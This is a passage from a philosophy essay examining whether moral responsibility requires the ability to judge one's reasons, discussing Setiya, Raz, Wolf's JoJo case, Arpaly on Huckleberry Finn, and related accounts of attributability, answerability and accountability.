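4. A belief about explanation does. Nora takes his distress as her reason when she believes that she is hereby keeping quiet because she believes the news would upset him, and when this belief itself moves her to keep quiet.
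5. She can have that belief without thinking that his distress justifies anything. So people can act for a reason without thinking it a good one.

Setiya put the point more directly in a 2010 paper, which Tenenbaum summarises. Everyone agrees that people sometimes act for bad reasons. A bad reason can therefore explain an action, and the agent can know that it does. If acting intentionally requires only that people know what they are doing and why, they need not think the reason is a good one.

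Silverstein finds Setiya's examples convincing but doubts his theory. Nora can believe that she is hereby keeping quiet only once she is doing so. The theory therefore does not explain how she reasoned while deciding, when she may have had to ask what favoured silence. It is also unclear why a belief about the causes of her behaviour should move her, when most such beliefs do not. Setiya calls the belief "desire-like", but that label does not explain why it motivates her. Defenders of the guise of the good have less trouble here, since many philosophers accept that judging an action to be good motivates people.

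Tenenbaum thinks the shorter argument confuses an onlooker's point of view with the agent's. A friend can say that Nora believes something on poor evidence, but Nora can hardly form a belief on evidence she considers inadequate. Similarly, a friend can explain Nora's silence by a reason the friend knows is bad, but this does not show that Nora could decide to stay silent for a reason she considers bad.

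Raz objects that Setiya cannot distinguish between explanations of the same action. Suppose Jill kills someone because she is jealous, because she is in a rage and because she will inherit his money. She may know that all three explanations are true, but only the inheritance explains why she decided to kill him and did not resist the urge. Setiya may have an answer, since his theory requires that one of the agent's own beliefs explain the action. Jill believes that she will inherit, but her jealousy and rage are not beliefs.

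Most of these objections concern Setiya's explanation of how people act for reasons. Someone could reject that explanation and still think that people can act for reasons they consider bad. Velleman's theory, for example, supposes that people have a general drive to understand their own behaviour. This drive would explain why people's beliefs about their actions and reasons can move them, and the theory does not require them to consider those reasons good either.

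### Narrower versions of the thesis

Some defenders have responded by narrowing the thesis. Raz limits it to actions that people perform with what he calls an independent intention, one they could have before acting, such as his intention to fly to New York next week. Someone who strokes their hair while talking does so intentionally but usually has no such intention. He also allows exceptions where something has weakened the agent's control, as when a kleptomaniac steals from a supermarket.

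Raz's hardest case is Jamie. A horrible accident has happened outside Jamie's window, and he knows that the sight will sicken him and that he can't help. He could stay away, but he goes to look, while denying that there is any good in looking. Raz concludes that Jamie does see some good in it, probably relief from the urge and a little pleasure, but disapproves of himself too much to admit it. People do deceive themselves in this way. But Raz's main evidence for the hidden belief is that Jamie could have resisted and did not, and this establishes Raz's conclusion only if the guise of the good is already true.

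Gregory holds that people want to do only what they believe they have some normative reason to do, whether or not they think it good. This fits several of the examples better than a view based on goodness does. A father who has promised his children that he will tie his right shoelace first today may think he has a reason to do so, though nothing good comes of it. Satan may believe he has reason to promote what is bad. A man who wants to destroy years of his own work after a row with his partner may think, while the mood lasts, that destroying it would be fitting.

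Gregory also has to explain Setiya's example of a man who flees his burning house without his family and says that the danger is no reason to flee. Gregory thinks the man does believe the danger is a reason, but one so weak compared with his family's lives that mentioning it would be misleading. This explains why the man would not bring the reason up himself, but it is less convincing when he has considered whether the danger is a reason and says it is not.

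Hlobil's claim that people take their reasons to be sufficient and undefeated covers only actions that result from practical reasoning. He derives it from Paul Boghossian's claim that anyone who draws a conclusion takes the premises to support it, and he argues that the case for Boghossian's claim applies equally to decisions. For instance, people are responsible for their reasoning, including practical reasoning, but not for thoughts that merely come to mind one after another. It also seems incoherent to think, "It would upset him, so I'll keep quiet, but that isn't a good reason to keep quiet."

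Some philosophers reject Boghossian's claim altogether. Hlobil finds his thesis most defensible in versions where "taking" is neither a belief nor a judgement. Even if he is right, those versions would not show that everyone who reasons about what to do takes their reasons as good ones in the demanding sense, which requires a judgement.

### Responding to a reason without judging it

Silverstein agrees with Setiya that people sometimes act for a reason without thinking that it justifies their action, but he thinks Setiya gives up too much to reach this conclusion. He considers an argument that people always see some justification for what they do. Its first premise is that to act for a reason, people must respond to the reason's apparent justifying force and not just to the fact that constitutes the reason. Its second is that they can respond to that force only by taking the fact to be a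 reason.

Setiya rejects the first premise. He holds that acting for a reason and responding to justifications are separate capacities, and that agency requires only the first. Silverstein objects that this makes it hard to understand criticism. When people tell the man from the burning house that he acted for a bad reason, they are criticising him partly for the badness of the reason. That makes no sense if he could not respond to whether a reason is good or bad. Silverstein says that every creature known to act for reasons can also sensibly be criticised in this way, and that Setiya cannot explain why.

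Silverstein admits he cannot prove that no agent could have one capacity without the other. His claim about known creatures also assumes that young children and animals who cannot take such criticism do not act for reasons, which is part of the dispute.

He prefers to give up the second premise and adopt a middle position, based on Velleman's proposal that people can respond to a reason's justifying force by noticing how the reason helps to make sense of the action. This requires that justifying an action and helping to make sense of it be the same property. If they merely always occurred together, a person could respond to one without responding to the other. The drawback is that the middle position therefore needs a reductive account of reasons, one that identifies being a reason with some property that can be described without words like "justify" or "ought".

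Silverstein concludes that these three claims cannot all be true:

- People sometimes act for a reason without seeing it as a justification.
- Acting for a reason requires responding to its apparent justifying force.
- Justifying force cannot be reduced to anything else.

He rejects the third and has defended a reductive account elsewhere. A philosopher who thinks such reductions are hopeless must either side with Setiya or accept some form of the guise of the good.

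### Weakness of will

People show weakness of will when they knowingly act against their own judgement about what to do. Most cases are compatible with Raz's and Gregory's views. If Nora thinks she ought to tell the baker, but also thinks that sparing him is some reason to stay silent, she still sees some good in silence.

Such cases are harder for Davidson, who held that someone who acts intentionally judges the action best. He distinguished a judgement that takes everything relevant into account ("given all this, it is best to tell him") from an unconditional one ("it is best to keep quiet"). Nora can make both without contradicting herself, though she is irrational not to bring the second into line with the first. His critics reply that people also act against their unconditional judgements. Hlobil faces a similar difficulty because he requires Nora to take her reason as sufficient and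 undefeated. He can say that she has contradictory beliefs or, if "taking" a reason this way only means that it seems so to her, that silence seems justified to her although she believes it is not.

The more serious test is the version of Nora who thinks that the baker's distress is no reason at all. Gary Watson describes a squash player with a similar desire. During a humiliating defeat, the player wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but sees nothing good in doing so. If he does it, Raz and Gregory must say that he and Nora are wrong about their own beliefs. Tenenbaum can say that hitting the opponent appears good to the player, although the player believes it is not. Setiya can accept both cases as described. So can Silverstein, who would add that Nora and the player are still responding to the apparent force of their reasons under some other description.

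Silverstein thinks that only someone "under the influence of theory", in David Wiggins's phrase, would reinterpret all such cases. As evidence, he says that he often acts against his view of what he has most reason to do, and that he can go on deliberating after settling that question. This counts against the claim that people always do what they think best, but less clearly against Raz, who requires only that they see some good in what they do. The squash player is better evidence against Raz. The most natural way to save the thesis is to say that the action merely appears good to the player, but an appearance that he rejects is not a judgement that he has a good reason.

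Weakness of will therefore gives some support to the view that people can act for a reason without judging it good on that occasion. It does not show that an agent could act for reasons without any capacity to evaluate them. Nora judged that the baker's distress was no reason, but failed to act on that judgement.

### Young children and animals

Young children and animals are a better test of whether an agent can act for reasons without the capacity to judge them. A child who hides a broken cup so that his mother won't be sad seems to act for a reason, but he may have no idea what would make it a good one. Raz says that adults credit children with beliefs and concepts the children only partly have, and that this helps them learn. He sets aside animals that lack concepts, because he believes the conditions under which they act intentionally are radically different.

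Gregory's view looks harder to apply because it concerns all desires. If a baby who wants milk must believe she has a normative reason to drink it, Velleman's objection about young children seems to apply to Gregory as well as to Davidson. Tenenbaum's version, on which wanting something is a way of regarding it as good, requires less. Some philosophers also suggest that a creature's desires can represent things as good even if it has no concept of goodness. Either proposal would let the guise of the good cover infants and cats, but a mouse could appear good to a cat in this sense without the cat being able to ask whether the mouse is good.

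Hlobil can accommodate children and animals in two ways. If practical reasoning is sophisticated, they do not engage in it, and his thesis does not apply to them. If it is simple, they do engage in it, so taking one's premises to be a good reason must be simple too. Neither answer implies that the child with the cup can question his reason.

Setiya's theory requires less than Raz's in one respect, since the child need not think his mother's sadness justifies anything. But the child must believe that he is hiding the cup because of something else he believes, and a very young child might find that at least as difficult as thinking that hiding it is a good idea. Silverstein's middle position has a similar problem. The child would not need the concept of a reason, but in Velleman's version he would need some grasp of how his mother's sadness helps make sense of what he is doing.

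None of these accounts shows that a creature which lets considerations guide its choices must also be able to judge them. The versions of the guise of the good that apply most easily to children and animals do so because they require less than a judgement. If Setiya and the other objectors are right, even adults can act for a reason without thinking it a good one. In that case, the fact that responsible agents act for reasons does not show that they must be able to judge those reasons. That requirement needs a separate argument, based on what responsibility involves.

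## Why might responsibility require judging one's reasons?

Philosophers have argued in three main ways that responsible agents must be able to judge their reasons. Some start from what makes an action a person's own, some from what people ask for when they ask someone to justify an action, and some from what it is fair to demand of anyone. These arguments apply to different kinds of responsibility and require different levels of judgement. An agent might only need to be able to evaluate its options in some way, or it might need to be able to evaluate them morally, or even to do so correctly.

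### Making an action one's own

Suppose Corey promises to keep a friend company after the friend's pet dies, but never arrives. The friend is hurt, but then learns that Corey has obsessive-compulsive disorder. Corey desperately wanted to come, but stayed at home switching the lights in every room on and off. Gorman (2018), in *The Minimal Approval View of Attributional-Responsibility*, offers two possible explanations for why blame now seems out of place. Corey may not have had enough control over what he did, or staying at home may not have expressed what he really wanted to do.

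The second explanation is typical of theories known as deep-self or real-self views. It suggests this argument:

1. An action is attributable to people only if it is their own, and not just the effect of something going on inside them.
2. An action is their own only if it comes from what they value.
3. Only an agent with the evaluative capacity values anything.
4. So no action is attributable to an agent that lacks the evaluative capacity.

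Harry Frankfurt began the modern discussion in 1971 by pointing out that people have desires about their own desires. A man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and a creature that has none a wanton. A wanton can reason about how to get what it wants, and can wait for it. But if it wants both to take a drug and to abstain, it doesn't care which desire moves it. An unwilling addict does care, and when he gives in he can say that the desire moved him against his will. Frankfurt thought that very young children and all non-human animals with desires were wantons.

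A person can care which desire wins without judging their reasons. Frankfurt said that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that people may form them capriciously. His willing addict is delighted to be addicted, so Frankfurt thought the addict could be responsible for taking the drug. Yet Schlosser described this same addict as knowing that he has no good reason to take it.

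Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the unwilling addict's desires conflict, giving him a further desire about which should win is "just to increase the number of contenders". He might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as a wanton is to first-order ones. Frankfurt had foreseen the problem and replied that people can commit themselves to a first-order desire so decisively that no further question arises about higher-order desires. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to ask further questions does not explain why one desire is more the person's own than another.

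Watson proposed instead that people identify with what they value, which may differ from what they want. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, and he regards giving up sex as a loss worth bearing. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no value in satisfying them, so he doesn't think he is losing anything. Some moral-sounding feelings aren't values either. Someone who grew up hearing that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no justification for staying married.

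On this account, a person's values are the considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, lead them to judge what they should do, all things considered. A free agent can act on these judgements. People can reject any one of their values, but only by relying on their other values. If they stepped back from all of them at once, they would have no point of view from which to judge. Values therefore have a connection to the person that mere desires lack.

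Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed deliberation. He argued that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on, an objection similar to Schlosser's against the desire-belief model. If Watson is right, an agent could judge its reasons without examining its own mind.

Charles Taylor argued in 1976 that the evaluations that matter are judgements of worth. A hungry swimmer who puts off lunch so that she can both swim and eat evaluates her options only by working out how to satisfy more of her desires. Taylor called such a person a simple weigher. A strong evaluator judges some desires to be base or cowardly, and may refuse to act on one for that reason alone. She can also ask whether she has understood what cowardice is. Taylor thought that people are responsible for their values as well as their actions, because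 they can always re-examine those values.

This is close to the demanding sense of taking something as a good reason, but it may be more than responsibility requires. Taylor says that someone who only ever weighed satisfactions would be impossibly shallow. But people criticise others for being shallow, and do not usually accept shallowness as an excuse.

Korsgaard's version of the argument begins with people's ability to question their desires. An animal's desires, she thinks, are its will, but a person who reflects on a desire cannot act on it without deciding that it is a reason. This decision depends on what Korsgaard calls the person's practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as a parent or a friend. Korsgaard concludes that no adult can truly be a wanton, because even someone who follows every passing desire is treating those desires as reasons, and so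 is acting on a principle.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel asks why the reflective self has to decide anything. People notice many things about themselves that call for no decision. They know they are mortal, for example, but cannot choose whether to be. Korsgaard could reply that people can choose whether to act on a desire. But someone might notice an impulse and let it take its course, and most of the time people act without reflecting on their desires.

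The most doubtful premise in the argument is that an action is someone's own only if it comes from what they value. If Nora judges that the baker's distress is no reason to hide the mistake and hides it anyway, her silence does not come from her values, but few people would deny that it is hers. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. A defender could reply that Nora was able to act on her values, whereas Corey was not. This reply still requires the evaluative capacity, but it makes the action Nora's because of the control she had rather than because the action expresses her values.

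Gorman rejects the premise, arguing that the only requirement deep-self views share is that agents approve, to some degree, of being moved in the way they are. On this analysis, people can approve of a motive without valuing what it leads them to do. Nomy Arpaly's examples of people who act well against their own judgement also count against the premise.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that attributability requires some kind of evaluation. On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends they would defend, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good life. A torturer who sincerely admires cruelty has values in this sense, and his admiration makes his cruelty reflect on him even more.

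### Asking for a justification

Angela Smith thinks moral criticism differs from an unwelcome description because the critic is asking for a justification. If someone tells Nora that she is dishonest, she can try to justify what she did or admit that she was wrong, but if they tell her that she is near-sighted, she has nothing to defend. Moral criticism therefore makes sense only when it concerns something that reflects the person's judgement.

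This suggests that nobody is answerable without the evaluative capacity. When we ask Nora to justify her silence, we are asking what she saw in favour of it. If she could not see anything as counting in favour of an action, she could have no answer, and it would be unreasonable to expect one.

People can judge reasons without making a choice. T. M. Scanlon (1998) drew attention to attitudes that depend on how people assess reasons, such as fear, admiration and intention. A rational person will normally stop being afraid of a dog once they conclude that it is harmless. Smith also includes much of what people notice and forget. A man who forgets his wedding anniversary did not choose to forget it, but his wife can still ask how he could, because what people forget often shows how much it matters to them.

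In Pamela Hieronymi's view, anyone who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it, and others can ask which considerations settled it. Her account does not require people to inspect their own attitudes. For Nora, the question is about the baker and his money. She must be able to treat his distress as relevant to whether to tell him, but she does not have to form a separate opinion about her own motives.

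Other philosophers argue that judging one's reasons is part of acting for a reason. They accept the guidance condition, on which people act for a reason only if they recognise some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves them to act. Korsgaard defends it with an example of Nagel's, in which conditioning makes a man put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. If the conditioning had made him put the coin in a drinks machine instead, he would be doing the sensible thing, but Korsgaard thinks he would be no more rational, because he would still not be acting on his own recognition of how the coin, the machine and the drink are connected.

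Peter Railton objects that conditioning could produce the recognition too. Nora's training might simply cause her to see a client's distress as a reason for silence. If she must then recognise a reason for seeing it that way, conditioning could produce that recognition as well, and so on without end.

Korsgaard's later work suggests that the regress could stop at principles people must follow to act at all. One is the principle of taking the means to one's ends. Nora could follow it just by treating certain considerations as reasons, without recognising the principle as a further reason. But if people can actively follow a principle without recognising it as a reason, it is hard to see why they couldn't also respond to a reason without recognising it as one.

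Answerability does not depend on the guidance condition. Suppose Nora puts off ringing the baker for weeks and tells everyone, including herself, that she is too busy. A colleague points out that she is afraid of disappointing him. Nora sees that this is true, decides that her fear is no reason to keep him uninformed, and rings him. She had not recognised her reason while she was acting on it, but her colleague could still sensibly challenge her about it. Some critics of the guidance condition therefore propose that an answerable person need only be able to accept or reject a reason once they know about it, and to change their conduct if they reject it. On this proposal, people must have the evaluative capacity but need not use it whenever they act.

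The weakest step in the argument from justification is the one from why someone acted to what they saw in favour of acting. The child who hid the broken cup can answer "why?" by saying that his mother would have been sad, without thinking that this justifies anything. A defender can reply that an answerable person must also be able to answer "Was that a good reason?", even if the answer is no. This is plausible, but it follows largely from what "answerable" means. Unless Smith is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, the argument doesn't show that every kind requires the capacity to judge one's reasons.

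It also doesn't show that the person must be capable of moral judgement. Scanlon thinks that someone who places no value on other people's lives has made a judgement about what matters, and that others can hold that judgement against him even if he cannot see what is wrong with it.

### Making fair demands

R. Jay Wallace's argument, which he set out in a 1994 book, concerns accountability. He holds that to hold people responsible is to hold them to moral obligations, and that this involves being ready to resent them if they break those obligations, or at least thinking that resentment would be fitting. The argument goes roughly as follows:

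1. Holding people accountable means making moral demands of them and being ready to blame or sanction them if they do not comply.
2. It is unfair to do this to someone who lacks the general ability to grasp moral reasons and govern their conduct by them.
3. Grasping moral reasons involves being able to judge that some considerations really count for or against an action.
4. So it is unfair to hold an agent accountable if it cannot judge moral reasons.

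Wallace calls the ability in the second premise reflective self-control. In the essays collected in *Normativity and the Will*, he argues that responsibility rests on rational powers like this one and does not require the ability to do otherwise. He also agrees with much of Watson's criticism of Frankfurt, because he thinks people make a desire their own by affirming its end rather than the desire itself.

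Responsibility might require judging one's reasons because moral demands are not only demands for good behaviour. As Strawson emphasised, people want goodwill from one another, and they want others to refrain from hurting them because of the reasons against it. An agent that cannot see those reasons cannot meet this demand, however well it behaves. Holding an agent accountable fairly may therefore require more than giving it a fair chance to avoid punishment. A dog can have a fair chance of avoiding a scolding without judging any reasons, if it can learn to keep off the sofa and its owner enforces the rule consistently.

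Hieronymi doubts that fairness is relevant in the way Wallace supposes. She argues that much of the force of resentment comes from the judgement that someone has shown disregard for another person. She thinks that if this judgement is true, making it is not unfair just because it hurts the wrongdoer.

Her objection exposes a difficulty in Wallace's argument. Penalties clearly should be fair, but someone may be able to avoid them just by obeying, without understanding why an act is wrong. People who express resentment do want the wrongdoer to understand what was wrong, but it is less obvious that resenting someone who can't understand is unfair. Wallace can reply that blame often combines a demand with a penalty. That makes his argument more convincing for openly calling people to account than for privately thinking badly of them.

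### JoJo

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up watching his father and comes to share his values. As an adult, he too sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes. Deep-self views imply that he is responsible, because he acts on desires he fully endorses. Wolf doubts that he is, because someone with his childhood could hardly have turned out differently and he cannot see that his values are wrong.

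Wolf requires responsible people to be sane, in a sense that includes being able to tell right from wrong. She does not require them to have chosen their own values, because nobody creates their deepest self from nothing. A bad upbringing can therefore reduce responsibility in a way that a good one does not. If a woman's parents taught her kindness so thoroughly that she cannot see the attraction of cruelty, she can still be responsible for being kind, because she sees correctly what matters. Wolf also concludes that some slaveholders and Nazis were not fully responsible, because they could not help having the mistaken values they got from their societies.

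Philosophers disagree about whether JoJo is responsible. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* presents him as a false positive, someone standard deep-self views wrongly count as responsible. But Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that their students needed considerable coaching before they would excuse him. To test this reaction, Faraci and Shoemaker gave each university student one of three stories and asked how blameworthy JoJo was for his actions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Thirty people read each story.

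| Story | Average blame |
|---|---|
| JoJo is a cruel dictator, and the story does not mention his childhood | 5.8 |
| His father brings him up in a country cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
| He has the same childhood, but at 21 spends a year abroad and sees leaders treat their subjects with respect | 4.93 |

JoJo's childhood made a statistically significant difference to how much people blamed him, but the year abroad did not. Nobody who read the second story, which is close to Wolf's own, said he was not blameworthy at all. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people thought JoJo should have known better, but blamed him less because his upbringing had made it hard for him to learn.

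This is evidence against Wolf's assumption that most people will share her view of JoJo. It is weaker evidence against her sanity condition, because none of the stories described him as unable to see that his values were wrong. Faraci and Shoemaker themselves point out that someone who doesn't know something may still be able to learn it. The survey also measured only judgments of blameworthiness. Some people may have meant that the torture showed how vile JoJo was, not that it would be fair to punish him for it.

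Faraci and Shoemaker also object that Wolf treats moral truths as facts that sane people can recognise, much as they recognise facts about physical objects. Some philosophers think that people instead construct moral standards by reasonable agreement. But Wolf's argument might work on that view too, since a person could also be unable to appreciate what reasonable people would agree to.

### Which judgements an agent must be able to make

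Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that responsibility requires the capacity for judgement in *Group Agency* (2011), their book about whether organised groups can be agents and be held responsible. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes their conditions. To be an agent, a system must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act when its surroundings do not match those goals. Even a simple robot can be an agent in this sense. But an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it also faces a choice between better and worse options, has the understanding and evidence it needs to make normative judgements about them, and has enough control to choose between them.

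JoJo's responsibility may depend on whether he lacks evidence or understanding. If he has merely never heard of another way to rule, he lacks evidence. He might then have an excuse for what he has done so far, but a year abroad could end that excuse. If he could hear every argument against torture and see no force in any of them, he would lack understanding and might be exempt, at least where cruelty is concerned.

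List and Pettit's condition does not settle what kind of normative judgement is necessary. The arguments from authorship, justification and fairness, if they succeed, have these consequences for three kinds of agent:

| The agent's abilities | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can be guided by considerations but cannot judge them | No | No | No |
| It can judge its reasons, but only by its own interests | Yes | Yes, if Scanlon is right | No |
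| It can make moral judgements, but cannot see that its moral values are wrong | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Some psychopaths may be able to judge their reasons only by their own interests. JoJo, as Wolf understands him, can make moral judgements but cannot correct them. Whether he has what Wallace calls reflective self-control depends on whether someone who consistently gets moral reasons wrong can grasp them. Wolf's answer is clearer because she thinks accountable people must be able to get moral reasons right.

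To meet Wolf's condition, agents must be able to judge their reasons correctly, but they need not actually do so. A slaveholder who could have seen that slavery was wrong, but preferred not to think about it, meets the condition and is responsible. He is hard to tell apart from someone who could not have seen it, since both may defend slavery with the same arguments and confidence.

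## Can someone be responsible without judging their reasons?

Huckleberry Finn, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel, sees nothing wrong with slavery. He is travelling down a river on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. His conscience bothers him because everyone he knows regards helping a slave to escape as theft, and Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never done Huck any harm. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to do it. When the opportunity comes, he can't. He concludes that he is weak-willed, and that since doing right is so much trouble, he might as well stay bad.

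Many readers admire Huck for helping Jim. If he deserves their admiration, people can deserve credit for an action they thought was wrong, even if they never judged their reason for it to be good.

### What moved Huck

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) calls this inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own best judgement. She thinks whether people who do this deserve praise depends on what moved them. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck was merely soft-hearted and couldn't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly thinks that if that was all that moved him, his reluctance was like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, and he deserves no credit because he wasn't acting for a reason at all.

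On the reading she prefers, Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself. They talk the same way and share the same superstitions, and at one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. He never concludes that Jim is his equal, but what he has noticed makes him reluctant to turn Jim in. So he helps Jim because Jim is a person, which is also why it is right to help him.

Huck may still do some judging. He thinks people should be loyal to their friends, although he also thinks Miss Watson's property rights matter more. If he helped Jim out of loyalty, he took his reason as a good one in the demanding sense, even though he thought it was outweighed. He is a counterexample only if he helped Jim because Jim is a person, without ever having judged that this was a reason to help.

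### Arpaly's theory of moral worth

Arpaly defines the moral worth of an action as how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. Two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant advised it, do not deserve the same praise. Kant's example was a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but only by accident. Arpaly thinks his doing right would still be an accident in a world where the profit motive always led to fair prices, because profit isn't what makes fair prices right. She concludes that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

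Wanting to do the right thing is not enough to deserve praise. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who sees nothing wrong with killing in general but thinks it wrong to kill a Jew. He badly wants to kill Tamara, and he holds back only because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. Her being Jewish has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her, so he deserves no praise for sparing her. If Huck does deserve praise, wanting to do the right thing isn't necessary either.

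Huck's struggle makes his case look stranger than it is. In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes Ted, who doubts that he is a moral man because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. But he cares that people shouldn't be miserable. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink so that she can relax and talk about it, though he believes that drinking is immoral. Ted is a decent man with silly opinions about morality, and plenty of people are like him.

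How much praise someone deserves depends on how deep their concern is. Joseph Goebbels recorded attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he regarded as weakness and overcame fairly easily. Suppose that one evening he was too tired to resist and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, for the same reasons that moved Huck. Arpaly thinks he would deserve hardly any praise because his compassion was shallow, whereas Huck didn't need to be tired to act on his. In her view, the depth of people's concern shows in what they notice and feel, and in how much it takes to stop them acting on it, regardless of whether they approve of it in themselves.

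Arpaly and Schroeder (*In Praise of Desire*, 2014) explain all this in terms of intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. They hold that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, having good will consists in having intrinsic desires for the right ends, "conceived of in the right way". The agent need not think of these ends as right. If people's happiness is what matters morally, wanting people to be happy is enough. People deserve praise for right actions that come from such desires and blame for wrong actions that show a lack of them. They deserve even more blame for actions that come from a desire for something bad, such as someone else's suffering.

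Deliberation plays a smaller role in this theory than in Korsgaard's or Watson's. People deliberate to settle what to think or do, but desires move them to deliberate. The ability to act for reasons therefore doesn't depend on the ability to judge them, which helps explain why some philosophers have applied the theory to AI systems.

Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds instead that an action has moral worth only if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the action is right. Huck, as Arpaly describes him, doesn't know that his action is right. Arpaly argues that it is inconsistent to praise both people who act from a desire to do right and people who act from motives like Huck's. If wanting to do right earns praise, it must also excuse people who honestly try to do right and get it wrong, including those who returned slaves to their owners out of duty.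 But ignorance can remove credit as well as blame. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison. So if honestly believing an action is right removes blame, honestly believing it is wrong should remove credit, and Huck would get none.

Anyone who praises Huck must therefore reject sincerity as an excuse for a slaveholder. Wolf could accept this, because she excuses JoJo, the dictator's son, for being unable to see what is wrong with his values, not merely for holding them sincerely.

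The theory has more trouble with people who find it hard to recognise certain moral reasons. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* describes Mike, an autistic man who wants others to do well and believes that knowing the truth always helps them. He often can't tell that a remark will hurt, and when his friends explain why it did, he finds the explanation far-fetched. Arpaly and Schroeder say that autism is morally neutral and that someone with the right desires can have good will without always noticing the right things. But Mike has also considered whether hurt feelings matter so much, and he doubts it. If he still isn't to blame, that is probably because nobody could reasonably expect him to see why they matter. Blame would then depend on what people can recognise as well as on what they want.

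### Forgetting the bourbon

Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, discuss a case that, unlike Huck's, involves no inner struggle. Al rings Randy to say that they are out of bourbon at the office, and Randy promises to buy some on his way in. But he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, goes past the liquor store, and remembers the bourbon only when he arrives. Al will blame him, and Randy owes him an apology, even though no choice or judgement of Randy's seems to explain why he failed to stop.

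Angela Smith and Arpaly would ask whether the lapse shows that Randy didn't care enough. Ordinary people may not see it that way. In *Responsibility for forgetting*, Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019) found in a series of studies that people hold others responsible for some of what they forget. These judgements varied with how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not with how much care that person had shown towards the task. This is evidence only about how people assign responsibility, and they could be mistaken, but the findings make it harder to explain blame for forgetting by a lack of concern.

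Murray and Vargas appeal to what they call vigilance, the ability to become aware of relevant considerations when they are needed. Nobody can keep everything in mind, so people put plans aside and link them to cues, such as the sight of a shop. Randy has this ability but did not use it as well as Al could reasonably expect of a friend. Faye, by contrast, is broke and walks past a store where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. She isn't at fault, because she couldn't have known from anything she had learned that she should go in.

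Psychologists' models of attention support this explanation up to a point. In one model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unconscious processes continually estimate the value of attending to each thing, and attention goes to whatever scores highest. In this model, Randy's paper still scored higher than the bourbon when he was outside the store. One could say that he had control because these processes generally respond to his aims, or that they got his priorities wrong, so he acted in ignorance and has an excuse. Either way, he never judged that the paper was a better reason to walk on than the bourbon was to stop.

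Murray and Vargas mean that Randy is accountable, so Al can fairly resent the lapse. If they are right, even this kind of responsibility doesn't require a judgement at the time, though it may still require an agent who can recognise how much a promise to a friend matters.

### Caring against one's judgement

Shoemaker used the serial killer's mother to argue that an attitude can reflect on people who are not answerable for it. He says the same of a woman who still cares for an abusive ex-boyfriend though she believes he doesn't deserve it. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, examines why Shoemaker thinks she isn't answerable. Shoemaker argues that asking people to justify an attitude is a way of communicating with them, so it is pointless unless they can give reasons, and this woman has none.

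Hubbs replies that there can be a point in asking anyway. He borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that "Why?" can be a fair question even when there is no answer. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" offers no justification, but he accepts that he could be asked for one. People sometimes ask "why?" to find something out, and sometimes to make the other person either defend what they did or disavow it. The thief can't undo the theft, but he can admit that nothing justified it. Similarly, the woman may be unable to stop caring, but she can admit that she shouldn't care, and in Shoemaker's story she does admit it. In that sense she is answerable, even though she can't justify caring. A puppy that destroys a sofa isn't answerable, because nobody could sensibly ask it to justify or disavow anything.

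This is a good reply to the claim that the woman isn't answerable. It gives less support to Smith's view that attitudes like hers embody a judgement, because the only judgement the woman admits to is that her ex-boyfriend is not worth it. Shoemaker can still say that the caring is hers because she cares, not because of anything she thinks about it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of theories that explain Huck's case in the same way. On these theories, a person's real self is what they truly value and care about, even if they haven't endorsed or noticed it, so Huck's conduct reveals more about him than his opinions do.

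### What a clean counterexample would need

All of these people can judge reasons. Huck weighs loyalty against property and gets the answer wrong. Randy would agree at once that his promise was a reason to stop at the store. The woman has considered whether she has any reason to care about her ex-boyfriend and concluded that she has none, and Hubbs's reply works only because she can do this. Since people can have a capacity and not use it, or use it badly, these cases count against the claim that responsible people must judge each reason they act on, but not against the claim that they must be able to judge reasons.

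Arpaly could reply that Huck's capacity to judge his reasons adds nothing to the credit he deserves and, if anything, got in his way. If his concern for Jim fully explains why people admire him, it is hard to see why someone with the same concern but without that capacity should deserve less credit. But this assumes that someone without the capacity could have the same concern. Perhaps a creature that couldn't judge any reasons also couldn't see Jim as a person, and would feel only the kind of tenderness people feel for cute animals.

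A convincing counterexample would therefore be an agent with all of these features:

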